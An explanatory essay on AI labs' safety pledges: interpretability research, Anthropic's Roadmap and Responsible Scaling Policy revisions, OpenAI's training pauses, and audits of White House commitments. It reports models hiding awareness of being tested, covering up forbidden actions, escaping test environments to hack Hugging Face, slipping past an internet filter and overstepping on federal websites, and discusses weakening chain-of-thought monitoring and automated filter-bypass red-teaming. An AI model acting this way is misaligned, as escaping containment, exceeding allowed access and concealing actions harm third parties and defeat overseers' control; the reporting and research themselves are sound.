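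In January 2025 researchers from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Apollo Research and several universities published a joint research agenda, *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025). Later that year Dario Amodei set a deadline in his essay "The Urgency of Interpretability". Longterm Wiki, an online reference work, gives Anthropic's target as being able to reliably detect most problems in a model by 2027. *Reverse engineering*, an entry in an online review of AI safety research, puts the number of full-time researchers in mechanistic interpretability at 100 to 200.

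In February 2026, Anthropic turned the promise into a goal of using interpretability in its safety assessments of new models by October. Researchers working on a long-term science now had to produce results in time for a product launch. Their findings were supposed to add to what behavioural tests could already show. Anthropic's *Previous goals* records only moderate confidence in this part of the plan, because applying the techniques to a new model might take longer than the company wanted to wait before releasing it.

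Google DeepMind's team had already changed course. It had put much effort into sparse autoencoders, small networks trained to re-describe a model's activations as a mixture of a few items from a very long list, in the hope that each item would stand for something a person could recognise. In March 2025 the team reported negative results from using them on practical tasks. That December, Neel Nanda, Josh Engels and colleagues announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025) that they had moved from "ambitious reverse-engineering" to working directly on safety problems. They would measure progress with proxy tasks, which are tests on today's models that stand in for a problem expected in later ones.

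Anthropic's team followed a year later. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) wrote in December that the team's main aim had historically been to understand fully how neural networks work, but that over the previous year it had shifted towards research likely to help with safety either immediately or within 6 to 18 months. Lindsey and Nanda had both co-written the joint agenda of January 2025, and within two years both were leading their teams away from the largest ambition it had set out for the field.

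Experimental results explain much of this. Fully explaining a model's mechanisms turned out to be very difficult, while a quite different method worked better than one might have expected. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) start with two copies of a model. The first turns an activation into a written description, and the second tries to reconstruct the activation from that description alone. The researchers train the pair to make the reconstruction as accurate as possible, which forces the description to carry real information about the activation.

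That training doesn't require the description to be true, so the researchers checked it against other methods. When they used the tool on Claude Opus 4.6 before its release, they found cases where the model believed it was being tested but did not say so. Lindsey reports that Anthropic now runs monitors based on such tools, though the team doesn't consider them reliable enough to be the main safeguard.

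A success like this would attract researchers regardless of what anyone had promised. In his talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda also credits particular results, including Anthropic's work on whether Claude Sonnet 4.5 could tell when it was being tested.

Lindsey also gives reasons that don't depend on which methods worked. Anthropic's models had attacked real systems and tried to cover up actions they weren't allowed to take, and the company needed to explain why, to itself and to the public. His team was also worried about how models would be monitored in the future. Developers have been monitoring them largely by reading their written reasoning, and Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than its predecessors at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. OpenAI has reported a similar decline in how far it can monitor GPT-6 Astra this way. If the trend continues, labs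 will need to look inside the models. This expectation has good evidence behind it, and it made some research urgent before the old method had failed altogether.

Beliefs about when powerful AI will arrive probably matter too. A theory that takes ten years to complete is very useful if powerful AI is twenty years away, but much less useful to a lab that thinks AI may take over the work of entire research teams within months. Researchers who expected to have more time could have persisted despite the same disappointing results.

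It is too early to say whether Anthropic will meet Amodei's target, since "by 2027" could mean the start of the year or the end. The change of direction may even help, because detecting most problems does not require understanding the whole network. But in December 2026 the team would not yet rely on these tools as its main defence, so they still need more work.

### Funders and their forecasts

Expectations about AI were guiding philanthropists before these programmes existed. Around the beginning of 2019, Open Philanthropy, a large American grant-maker, was setting up a Worldview Investigations team to examine the beliefs behind its choice of causes. Carlsmith, who joined the team that year and later led it, remembers in *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* (2025) that one summary of the hypotheses it was investigating was "AI soon, AI fast, AI big, AI bad". His colleague Ajeya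 Cotra wrote a long report on the first of these, trying to estimate when transformative AI might arrive.

Open Philanthropy was paying people to check whether its expectations were sound, which complicates the picture of funders carried along by hype. But by Carlsmith's account, those beliefs were already driving its priorities when the investigation began. Staff examining their own employer's assumptions are not in the best position to reject them, although the expectations of "soon" and "fast" have held up well since 2019.

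In November 2025 Carlsmith moved to Anthropic to help write Claude's constitution, the document describing how the company wants its model to behave. A philanthropic foundation had supported him for years while he developed his views on AI risk, and Anthropic then hired him to apply them. Ideas could travel from funders to labs in this way, though one career can't show that funders set the labs' agendas.

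### Anthropic grades itself

One of the goals in Anthropic's Frontier Safety Roadmap also concerned the constitution. Anthropic introduced the Roadmap in February 2026, when it rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy. It describes the goals as "nonbinding but publicly-declared" and promises to grade its own progress openly.

Anthropic's explanation for publishing its Roadmap goals is close to the promise–requirement cycle, except that the company hopes to start the cycle deliberately. Many of the goals require cooperation between departments that don't report to one another. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (Anthropic, 2026) adds that such work can conflict with "immediate competitive and commercial priorities". Managers make a goal embarrassing to neglect by announcing it. Each Roadmap goal has a target date, older versions stay online, and a public log lists every change. OpenAI's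 pledge of computing had none of these features.

| Goal | Target date | Position on October 19, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Begin one to three "moonshot" security projects | April 1, 2026 | Completed; two projects under way by April 2 |
| Finish the first stage of those projects | May 15 and September 30, 2026 | The May date moved to September 30; both "broadly achieved" |
| Write an internal report on how long to keep customers' data | April 1, 2026 | Completed March 29; no further goal |
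| Publish proposals for policymakers | July 1, 2026 | Declared complete July 8 |
| Check that training and behaviour follow Claude's constitution | October 1, 2026 | Retired |
| Find ways around its own safeguards better than outside hackers do | January 1, 2027 | Completed October 6 |
| Automate investigations of attacks that use Claude | January 1, 2027 | Pending |
| Keep and analyse records of all critical AI development ("eyes on everything") | January 1, 2027 | Pending |
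| Make a long list of security improvements | July 1, 2027 | Pending; Anthropic added two areas |

Anthropic has closed five of its goals from February and counts four of them as completed. But three of those four only required it to write or start something, and it had said it was highly confident about two of them. A company can get a good record by choosing goals like these.

The remaining success is more impressive. Anthropic pays outsiders who find ways past the filters that stop Claude from helping with biological weapons. It set out to build an internal system that would find such weaknesses better than all of these people together, and said it was only moderately confident of succeeding. It then tried the system on eight questions from its reward programme against three generations of filters, for 24 comparisons in all. According to Anthropic, the system beat the best human entry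 in 23 of them and tied in the other. It took one or two days, while the human contests had taken weeks or months. The comparisons used only the best single entry on each question, not the participants' combined findings. Anthropic judges that its system's findings were also more substantial in aggregate, which was the test it had set in February, and it finished almost three months early.

The constitution goal went less smoothly. Anthropic had planned to review a representative sample of its training data for conflicts with the constitution. It tried this, found nothing that its existing checks had missed, and stopped doing it routinely. It also tested its arguments about alignment less extensively than it had intended. When it set the goal, the company had been more confident about this testing than about its interpretability work, which has featured in all its recent reports on new models.

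Anthropic retired this goal without saying whether it was met. Dropping a check that finds nothing is sensible, and the results clearly changed the research agenda. But the company does not explain why it did less testing than planned, and someone grading an outside contractor would probably have marked that part incomplete.

Anthropic had made an earlier change to the same goal. In February it promised to update the public constitution within 90 days of changing the version it used internally. In July it changed this to within 90 days of deploying a model trained on the new version. Anthropic called the change a clarification, but it also gives the company more time, because the 90 days now start only after a model has been trained and deployed.

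In the policy, Anthropic says it will "strive to avoid" making a goal less ambitious simply because it cannot achieve it. When the company postponed part of the security work from May to September, it said it wanted the staff to work on more urgent security improvements. That may well have been the right decision, but a company short of engineers can nearly always say it left one project unfinished because another mattered more, so the rule excludes very little. Anthropic later judged that it had broadly achieved the substance of this goal, although it had not focused on the physical security controls in the original plan.

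When the Roadmap first appeared, Zvi Mowshowitz complained that it contained "public goals" that were not commitments. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, he also objected that the commitments in the rest of the policy were not really commitments. The Anthropic employee who led the rewrite defended it in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, arguing in part that some of the old requirements had been "distorting our safety efforts". Both points seem right. A strict requirement can keep people working on something that has stopped being useful, like the review of training data that found nothing, but a loose one lets the company stop work for worse reasons.

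After finishing its report on data retention, Anthropic began a major project to improve its practices but declined to add a dated public goal, because "other internal processes" were already providing enough pressure. This decision is the best clue to whether publicity changes anything, since it shows that Anthropic thinks some safety work goes ahead without a public promise. Presumably Anthropic believes that the goals it did publish needed the extra pressure, but outsiders have no evidence of that beyond its word.

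The "eyes on everything" goal, due on January 1, 2027, should be a better test than the goals Anthropic has closed so far, because nearly every research team would have to let the company collect and analyse records of its work. Anthropic says the Roadmap exists to produce this kind of cooperation between departments. If the company misses a goal, the policy requires it to say so in a later Risk Report, its regular public account of the dangers its models pose.

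## Case history: the pledge to pause

Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy two months after OpenAI announced its Superalignment team, which lasted ten months. The policy is still in force, but in February 2026 Anthropic withdrew the policy's best-known promise, which was to stop developing and deploying more powerful models if it could not make them safe enough. Anthropic still delayed its next model nine months later.

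### The policy of 2023

In September 2023, language models were essentially chatbots. Anthropic wanted rules for dangers that did not exist yet, so it made if-then commitments, which tie safeguards to what a model can do. If a model could help someone build a biological weapon, for example, the company would have to protect it better against misuse and against theft of its weights, the numbers that make up the model. Anthropic called each set of safeguards an AI Safety Level, or ASL. It described ASL-2 and ASL-3 in detail but left ASL-4 and above largely undefined, because it could not yet tell what models several generations away would need.

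Anthropic committed to pausing development and deployment if it finished a dangerous model before it finished the safeguards, as Williams and Freund explain in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an assessment for the research organisation GovAI. The promise was easy to keep at first because no model yet posed the dangers that would have triggered it.

Anthropic later listed four effects it had hoped for. Its staff would treat safeguards as a requirement for launching a model, and so build them faster. Other companies would adopt similar policies. When a model crossed a threshold, the evidence would help persuade rivals and governments to act too. By the time models needed safeguards that no company could provide alone, such as strong protection against misuse by foreign states, governments would see the danger and help.

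Anthropic could speed up its own work on safeguards without anyone's help. Everything else on the list depended on rivals and governments taking on the roles Anthropic had given them, and the pledge would become much harder to keep if they didn't.

At least on paper, Anthropic's rivals OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within months, and Williams and Freund count 11 companies that have followed Anthropic. California, New York and the EU then wrote laws that require such frameworks, so Anthropic had unusual influence over rules it would have to obey. The policy also gave people a respectable reason to let AI development continue, as campaigners for an immediate halt soon complained.

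The pledge probably helped with hiring as well. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, writes that many recruits joined the company because of some responsible practice. He asks them to tell the companies they turned down which practice it was, and says those companies almost always become much more interested in it. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, likes this but suspects that some candidates name a practice to look like a good fit for Anthropic. Amodei doesn't single out the RSP, but by his account responsible practices attract staff, which makes them promissory resources.

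### How the exception grew

The pledge always had an exception for what other developers might do. The exception was extremely narrow at first, but Anthropic widened it in the second version of the policy and rebuilt the policy around it in the third. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (April 2025), its counterpart to the RSP, also included such an exception.

| Policy | What another developer must have done | What the lab may then do |
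|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, first version (2023) | Scaled up so recklessly that a global catastrophe is imminent | Loosen its own restrictions |
| Anthropic, second version | Passed one of Anthropic's thresholds, or come close to passing it, without equivalent safeguards | Lower its own safeguards, while urging the US government to regulate |
| OpenAI (April 2025) | Built or released a model with dangerous abilities without comparable safeguards, which OpenAI must rigorously confirm | Adjust its safeguards, if it says so publicly, adds no meaningful risk overall and stays more protective than the other developer |
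| Anthropic, version 3.0 (February 2026) | Nothing | Start from a lower level of safeguards, and raise it if others do or if Anthropic has a clear lead |

The first exception was for an emergency. The second was for ordinary competition, since any lab might expect to meet a rival with weaker safeguards. OpenAI's wording is stricter than Anthropic's second version in one respect, because it applies only if a rival has already acted, not if one is about to. OpenAI must also keep its safeguards stronger than the rival's, which limits how far it can lower them.

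Anthropic's safeguards depend on what its rivals do in both the second version and version 3.0, but the two versions differ when Anthropic can't tell how well a rival protects its models, which must be the usual situation. Under the second version, Anthropic would have kept its strong safeguards until it learned that the rival's were weaker, whereas under version 3.0 it can carry on with weaker safeguards until it learns that others have adopted stronger ones.

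### The safeguards of May 2025

The policy had its clearest effect on Anthropic in May 2025, when the company activated its ASL-3 safeguards. These include classifiers, filters that check what a user asks and what the model answers. The safeguards are mainly meant to stop people with modest resources and expertise from getting help with chemical or biological weapons. Anthropic says the RSP gave it an incentive to develop the filters, and it has kept improving them.

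This looks like the promise–requirement cycle working as the company intended, since a sentence written in 2023 became a specification that engineers had to meet. But the evidence that the RSP was the cause comes from Anthropic itself, and a company selling a powerful chatbot would have had good reasons to block questions about nerve gas anyway. Some other companies introduced similar filters for biological weapons, but many of them had also published frameworks, so we can't tell from them what a lab without one would do.

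The obligation was also manageable. Anthropic describes the burden on the company as reasonable, although Holden Karnofsky, who led the later rewrite, has stressed how much effort the safeguards took. Anthropic did not have to delay anything long enough for a rival to get ahead, so the episode shows that it would keep a promise that required moderate sacrifice, but not that it would have paused.

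The threshold was less effective at persuading outsiders. Anthropic had expected to be able to say that a model had crossed the threshold and that everyone should now act, but it often couldn't tell whether a model had crossed it. Its models passed most of the quick biology tests, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low, but passing did not prove that the risk was high. It supported a long laboratory trial to find out more, but the results were ambiguous, and more powerful models are available by the time such studies finish. Anthropic could put safeguards in place as a precaution, but the fact that a model might have crossed the threshold was a weak argument for asking a competitor to do the same.

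### Why Anthropic withdrew the pledge

Anthropic published version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy on February 24, 2026. Williams and Freund point out that Anthropic used to describe the policy as a promise to the public not to build or release a model that could cause a catastrophe until it had adequate safeguards. Version 3.0 drops that language. Anthropic still commits to its ASL-3 protections regardless of what others do, but it moved many of the more demanding safeguards to a list of recommendations for the whole industry.

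Anthropic blamed politics as well as the ambiguous thresholds. It said that governments had come to care more about competitiveness and growth than about safety, and that the federal help it had counted on in 2023 hadn't come. It also argued that one company could not meet some of the higher requirements alone. It cited the research institute RAND, which describes its top security standard, meant to stop the most capable state hackers, as "currently not possible". Anthropic could have defined ASL-4 and ASL-5 loosely enough to pass, but thought this would defeat the purpose of the policy.

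The main argument was that if Anthropic stopped to build safeguards and its rivals didn't, it would fall behind, less careful companies would lead, and it would lose its ability to do safety research. Williams and Freund report that Anthropic also thought the old policy gave it a reason not to admit that a model had crossed a threshold, because the admission could trigger very costly safeguards or even a pause.

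These reasons don't include an accident or near miss. Competition is a better explanation, but only a partial one, because Anthropic had competitors in 2023 too. By the time it changed the pledge, Anthropic no longer expected governments and rivals to join in before the costly safeguards fell due, and its models were getting closer to the levels that would require them. Anthropic said openly that it was restructuring the policy before it reached those levels. This fits the prediction that a lab will protect its commercial position when a voluntary pledge gets in the way, except that Anthropic changed the pledge in advance and so never had to break it.

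One of the less noticed changes concerned AI that speeds up AI research. The old policy had two thresholds. The first was for a model that could fully automate the work of an entry-level remote researcher at Anthropic. If a model reached it, Anthropic had to make an "affirmative case" explaining how it had reduced the risks to an acceptable level. The second, higher threshold was for a model that dramatically accelerated progress. Version 3.0 has only one threshold, for a model that could make two years of progress, at the pace of 2018 to 2024, in one year. Anthropic now only recommends that companies whose models reach it make a strong argument for safety, and commits itself to pursuing the relevant goals of its Frontier Safety Roadmap.

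### A broken promise?

Some people who had relied on the pledge accused Anthropic of making it look more binding than it was. Williams and Freund think the accusation has some merit, because many readers thought the commitment was firm and Anthropic did not correct them. Karnofsky calls the change a move away from "implied" commitments to pause, while others say the original commitment was stronger than that.

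Anthropic doesn't seem to have literally broken its promise, because the exception was always there and the company changed the text before it had to choose whether to pause over any model. But this is little comfort to anyone who relied on the pledge, since they lost its protection when the risk seemed to be growing.

Williams and Freund, writing for themselves and not for GovAI, were rather negative about version 3.0 at first but became more positive as they studied it. Their main argument in its favour is that a company admitting what it won't do is better than the alternatives. Anthropic could have kept the pledge and paused, which by its own reasoning would have let others take the lead. Or it could have kept the pledge and used the exception, which would have given it an incentive to argue that its own model added little to the danger, even when that was false.

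They also value what Anthropic added. It now publishes a Risk Report every three to six months, which assesses the overall danger from its models and explains why it is going ahead. The reports can cover models that only its staff use. According to Williams and Freund, no other frontier company explains its decisions in such a structured way. Anthropic also promised a significant effort to match any rival's more effective safeguards if the cost is comparable.

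However, they expect that Anthropic is now more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks. Stopping work signals to everyone that a company takes the danger seriously, and reporting an unacceptable risk while carrying on will not cause the same alarm. They also worry that other labs, many of which copied the RSP, will copy the weakening and skip the reports. Anthropic still decides what to black out in its reports. It could have promised a minimum number of staff for its safety goals, or required the board to approve the release of very capable models, and neither would have been much of a burden.

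In their assessment, they were less troubled by the loss of the pledge than they might have been, partly because they had already thought Anthropic was unlikely to pause. If specialists had discounted the promise all along, withdrawing it removed little real protection. But in that case, for more than two years Anthropic got credit for the pledge mainly from people who knew less about it, who may well have included recruits, customers and legislators.

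Williams and Freund also see a gap in Anthropic's reasoning. If the problem is that no lab can risk slowing down alone, the obvious remedy is regulation that slows all of them, and they think Anthropic was not pushing for it as hard as its own logic required. By the autumn, its chief executive was pushing for it that hard.

### OpenAI's pauses

OpenAI was the first lab to pause, after its models broke out of a test environment in July 2026 and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and four other services. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that Altman called it the first security breach he had experienced "viscerally" and said it had forced OpenAI to pause training. The same month, employees of frontier labs published *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement with 1,386 signatories. They asked the US government to support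 an international effort to build tools for slowing automated AI development, and wrote that every company is under intense pressure not to slow down alone.

Then, on August 7, it was found that OpenAI's Astra model might have critical cyber capabilities. In OpenAI's framework, this means roughly that a model can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended real systems without human help. For a model at that level, the framework requires OpenAI to "halt further development" until it has specified good enough safeguards.

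OpenAI did something milder. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, which OpenAI published on August 18, 2026, describes a two-week pause in reinforcement learning, the stage in which a model learns by trial and reward, for its latest models intended for release. OpenAI kept its largest planned run on hold. Smaller runs continued, and so did some of Astra's own training, in more secure surroundings. OpenAI could defend this on the grounds that the evidence was preliminary and that Astra only "may" have reached the threshold. The same ambiguity troubled Anthropic, and here it left room for a partial halt. When OpenAI wrote the framework in 2025, it expected to update it again before any model became this capable. It was now promising another revision when Astra might already be that capable.

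OpenAI wrote that the measures brought "great cost and delays to frontier research", and estimated that its new monitoring uses about 20 percent as much computing as the model activity it covers. But the company was selling Astra by September 11, five weeks after the finding.

The framework seems to deserve little of the credit for these pauses. *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (Forlini, 2026) points out that the framework had committed OpenAI to pausing at the critical level, and the company's strictest security rules do apply to Astra. But OpenAI had stopped some of its research right after the Hugging Face incident, before it reached its finding about Astra. The company told reporters that the new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically", but its own account lists the incident first among the reasons for slowing down.

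At a staff meeting in September, Altman raised the idea of a voluntary pause coordinated with rival labs. Siddiqui (2026), in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*, notes that OpenAI was so short of computing power that it had temporarily stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 ChatGPT Pro plan. A pause that also bound its competitors would have hurt OpenAI less then than at most other times, though this doesn't prove that the shortage was the motive.

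On September 20, an OpenAI agent in a training run found a gap in the filter meant to keep it off the live internet, and reached a public chatbot. According to the company's explanation, quoted in IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026), its case that the run was safe had assumed that the model could not get online and that monitoring would catch any attempt that succeeded. OpenAI stopped the run, and later paused all other training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models. *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026) reports that the company expects to have to "hit pause" again, and that it announced the wider pause hours after disclosing that its agents had acted beyond their instructions on federal websites.

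The pause ended on October 1. In *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November, OpenAI says that frontier training now runs without live internet access and that the company can stop a job's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt.

OpenAI stopped in September because an assumption in its safety argument had turned out to be false. No capability threshold was involved. OpenAI seems to have drawn a general lesson, since its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, dated September 28, proposed that labs should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Under such a rule, a lab would have to show why the run is safe, and stop if the reasons no longer held. It would not have to decide whether a model is dangerous enough to need safeguards, which is where Anthropic's thresholds had failed. The weakness is that the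 lab still writes and judges its own argument.

### Amodei's case for slowing down

A week before that incident, Amodei had published *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), which gave two reasons for slowing the improvement of AI. The first was that progress had become drastically faster since the summer because AI was helping to build its successors. The second was that he thought agents like those that attacked Hugging Face could have caused a catastrophe if they had been more capable. He told other companies to act as if the Hugging Face incident had happened to them, and acknowledged that Anthropic had experienced similar but less severe incidents.

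Amodei proposed three steps and stressed that "pacing does not mean halting". First, outside evaluators would work inside each lab with much the same access as employees, which Anthropic immediately committed to allowing. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with help from governments where competition law is an obstacle. Finally, democracies would try to reach an understanding with authoritarian states.

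He also said he had not supported a pause in 2023 because the models were too simple to have the faults that researchers needed to study, so nobody could have said what to do with the extra time. He compared studying those models to learning about human psychology from experiments on bacteria. Current models can deceive and hack, so he thought a year or two of delay would now be well spent.

This argument is reasonable, but it fits poorly with the history of the RSP. Anthropic promised to pause when, by Amodei's account, pausing would have been useless, and withdrew the promise about seven months before he announced that slowing down had become necessary. He could reply that the pledge was always meant for later models and that a pause by one company would still do little good, but Anthropic still gave up its own commitment to pause before asking for an industry-wide slowdown.

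Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, accepts that Amodei's concern is genuine but thinks it "clearly takes a back seat to his commercial ambitions", since Amodei was not worried enough to postpone Anthropic's stock market listing. Karpf also thinks all the proposals benefit Anthropic and will be open to revision if they get in its way. Laws that make everyone do the testing Anthropic already does would give it an advantage.

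Karpf's best point is that the evaluators would struggle to stay independent. Amodei compares them to the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks, but banks accept these supervisors because the government forces them to. Karpf asks who would pay the evaluators at a lab. He argues that they are hardly independent if the AI industry's funders pay them as much as Anthropic's staff, and that if they earn a fifth as much for the same skills, they will eventually apply for a job at Anthropic. He expects them to be more like Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that failed to check Enron.

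Karpf's broader charge, that Amodei wants the industry to regulate itself, has held up less well. In his November essay Amodei asks for mandatory testing by government agencies or organisations they license, and for a government power to block dangerous models. He also wants states to be free to pass stricter laws, and opposes any weakening of companies' liability for the harm they cause. The charge of commercial advantage is harder to dismiss. Amodei himself recommends coordinated pacing because it would give labs time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage", and his own company had the most advantage to preserve.

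The wider coordination he wanted also needed a willing government. Condon reports that President Trump agreed in September to share information with China about AI dangers, but then told reporters the US would not be "putting on brakes".

### A threshold met in advance

On November 10, Anthropic disclosed in an amended S-1 that it had met its policy's threshold for AI-accelerated progress. It based this on "what we expect from future models and our overall rate of progress" rather than on observations of current models. The threshold applies whether the acceleration is observed or only expected.

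A forecast had taken the place of the intended test result. Acting on a forecast lets a lab prepare before the dangerous model exists, which solves one of the problems of 2025, when Anthropic waited for laboratory results that came too late to be useful. But forecasts are even harder for outsiders to check than tests, and a lab could use one to declare a threshold early or to delay declaring it.

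ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026) reports an outside estimate by METR, a nonprofit that Anthropic had invited to examine its internal data and interview its staff. METR estimated that the company was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, and thought AI's own help was much of the reason. That sounds very close to the policy's threshold of two years' progress in one. But METR compared recent years on one kind of task, while the policy refers to AI progress in general between 2018 and 2024, so the estimate doesn't show whether Anthropic had reached the threshold.

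The announcement required little of Anthropic. Under version 3.0, the company only has to pursue Roadmap goals, which it is free to rewrite, and no longer has to make an affirmative case for safety.

Defenders of the rewrite can still take some encouragement from this. They had argued that heavy penalties gave Anthropic a reason to deny crossing a threshold, and once the penalties were lighter, the company declared a crossing before it strictly had to, as their argument predicts. But Anthropic had other reasons to do so. Five days earlier, METR had published its estimate and said that Anthropic's August risk report had understated the acceleration. Anthropic was also nine days from selling shares to the public, which gave it a legal reason to be forthcoming. Investors might even be pleased by the news, since the company's plan depends on AI improving AI and the declaration suggested that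 this was on course.

### Six weeks

Anthropic went public on November 19 and raised $81 billion, the largest initial public offering on record. On November 30, Amodei announced in the second part of his essay that the company had delayed pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, for its next model. Pretraining would start in January instead of November so that the company had time to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights. Amodei called a delay of at least six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American labs are rarely more than a few months apart, and said that no incident had prompted it. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) reproduces the passage.

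*Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) describes other voluntary steps, including paused model launches. Under the most novel one, Anthropic will wait 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using it for research on making later models more capable. The company calls this an experiment, and Amodei wants a law requiring every lab to wait 60 to 90 days.

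Lifland (2026) reports in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* that, in the AI Futures Project's model of AI progress, the six-week delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only 2 to 3 days, about 6 percent of the delay's length. Lifland thinks the model slightly underestimates the effect. The effect is small because Anthropic did not stop its research. Its staff can keep running experiments and refining methods with the models they already have, so starting one training run later delays only part of the work.

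The waiting period does more, because it applies to each new model in turn. The AI Futures Project estimates that if Anthropic kept it up while AI took over AI research, it would delay full automation of that research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four weeks. In *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, Gould and Bostock (2026) similarly estimate that a 14-day wait would delay superintelligence by 37 days. They used the AI Futures Project's model, so their result is not independent confirmation. If that model overstates how sharply research speeds up, both estimates are wrong.

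These numbers are small by Amodei's own standard. He had written that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk, but even a 60-day wait works out to about four months. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, had earlier compared Amodei to someone driving through thick fog near the Grand Canyon at 90 kilometres an hour who proposes slowing to 50. After reading the second essay, he decided that 85 would have been more accurate. Lifland thinks the waiting period is worth practising, but he wants an immediate pause in AI research followed by an attempt to negotiate a slowdown with China.

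A delay can be expensive for a company without making the world much safer, so the forecasts don't show that Anthropic gave up little by pledging to pause. How much it gave up depends on what it would have done otherwise. One commenter on StanislavKrym's post suggested that Anthropic might have just finished a round of pretraining and had other uses for its computers until January. Another thought that someone inside would expose a fake pause. A third pointed out that the company was also moving researchers from capabilities to safety, which would be odd to do for show. Outsiders can't yet tell how much Anthropic gave up, but evaluators with employee-like access could find out.

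Anthropic's shares rose 15.9 percent on the day of the announcement. ABC News gives no reason for the rise, and a single day's trading in a newly listed company isn't enough to establish one. But the rise makes it hard to argue that investors punished Anthropic for slowing down.

The old pledge no longer existed by the time of the delay. Amodei attributes the delay to Anthropic's decision to hold its next generation of models to a higher standard than it could then meet. The 2023 policy would have required something similar, but this time nobody outside the company knew the standard beforehand or could have demanded that Anthropic apply it. In the same essay, he calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", and adds in brackets that Anthropic would stop if it ever came to believe that AI could not be built safely. Anthropic therefore still promises to stop, but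 the promise now depends on the company changing its mind rather than on a test.

If no incident caused the delay, the remaining explanations are expectations and competition. Anthropic had just said that it expected its future models to accelerate AI research, which is a good reason to want better security before training one. It was also in a good position to wait, since Karpf had described it in September as winning the race, and OpenAI had since lost time to its own safety problems. Version 3.0 commits Anthropic to stronger safeguards when others adopt them or when it has a clear lead, and by November it could argue that both conditions were met. The weaker policy would lead us to expect a delay under those conditions, so the delay doesn't show what Anthropic would do if it were behind.

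## Audits: which pledges were kept

Measuring how often AI companies keep their promises requires checking many companies against the same list of pledges. Researchers have done this most thoroughly for the commitments companies made to the White House in 2023, and less so for the Seoul commitments of 2024.

### The White House commitments

In July 2023 seven companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, made eight commitments to the Biden administration. Eight more companies signed that September, and Apple joined in July 2024. They promised to:

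- attack their own models in search of dangerous behaviour, which is called red-teaming
- share information about risks with each other and with governments
- protect their model weights from theft
- reward outsiders who report flaws
- mark sound and images made by AI
- publish what their models can do and where they fall short
- study AI's risks to society
- apply AI to problems such as cancer and climate change

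The companies said they would keep these promises until laws covered the same issues. Nobody set up a way to check.

Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, scored all 16 companies that signed the commitments. They split the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, worded as in the pledges, and looked for evidence of each in what the companies had published by the end of 2024. OpenAI came first with 83.3 percent, followed by Anthropic with 80 percent and Google with 76.7 percent. Apple, which had signed only five months before the cut-off, came last with 13.3 percent. The average was 53.3 percent. Companies did worst on protecting model weights, where the average was 17 percent and 11 of the 16 scored zero.

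### From a pledge to a score

The commitment on model weights included setting up a "robust insider threat detection program" to catch employees who might steal or leak a model. To get the point, a company had to run such a programme for its models or AI services. Wang and colleagues gathered each company's own documents and used an AI search tool to find more. Two of them then separately scored every company, each giving a source and a quotation.

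Anthropic received the point because its Responsible Scaling Policy mentions an insider risk programme among its security measures. Nvidia did not, because it sells such protection to clients but does not clearly say that it uses the protection internally. OpenAI also scored zero, although the source listed beside its score is an article titled "OpenAI is Hiring Someone to Investigate its Own Employees". Wang and colleagues did not count press reports, so OpenAI could have had a programme and still missed the point. Palantir passed automatically because, as far as the researchers knew, it does not develop frontier models.

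The two scorers agreed on 363 of the 480 scores, or 75.6 percent, before the whole team settled the rest. They would have agreed on about half by chance, so the scoring left a lot of room for judgment. Only one indicator separates the top two, OpenAI and Anthropic, so their order means little.

The average also differs between versions of the paper, mainly because of Palantir's automatic points. The abstract on the publisher's web page gives an older figure of 52 percent. Wang and colleagues later added five points out of 480, which raised the average by one percentage point. Three were Palantir's points for protecting weights, and the other two went to Scale AI and Salesforce for sharing information. The published paper gives 53.3 percent in its results section but 54 percent in its abstract.

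The same change raised the average for protecting model weights from 17 to 22.9 percent and left ten companies at zero, although the text still lists 11. The older average is more informative because Palantir did not earn its points by protecting any weights.

Automatic points had a larger effect on the commitment to mark AI-made content, where companies averaged 92.2 percent. Half of the companies do not make models that produce sound or images, so they each received all four points without doing anything. Leaving out these 32 points and Palantir's three would lower the overall average to about 50 percent and Anthropic's score from 80 to 77 percent.

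### Cheap pledges and costly ones

If the pledges were mostly empty talk, companies should have kept the easy ones and neglected the rest. The highest- and lowest-scoring indicators partly fit this prediction.

| What the companies promised | Companies credited, out of 16 |
|---|---|
| Report what their models can do | 16 |
| Join a forum on safety standards and practices | 16 |
| Report what their models should not be used for | 15 |
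| Share non-public information about risks with governments | 2 |
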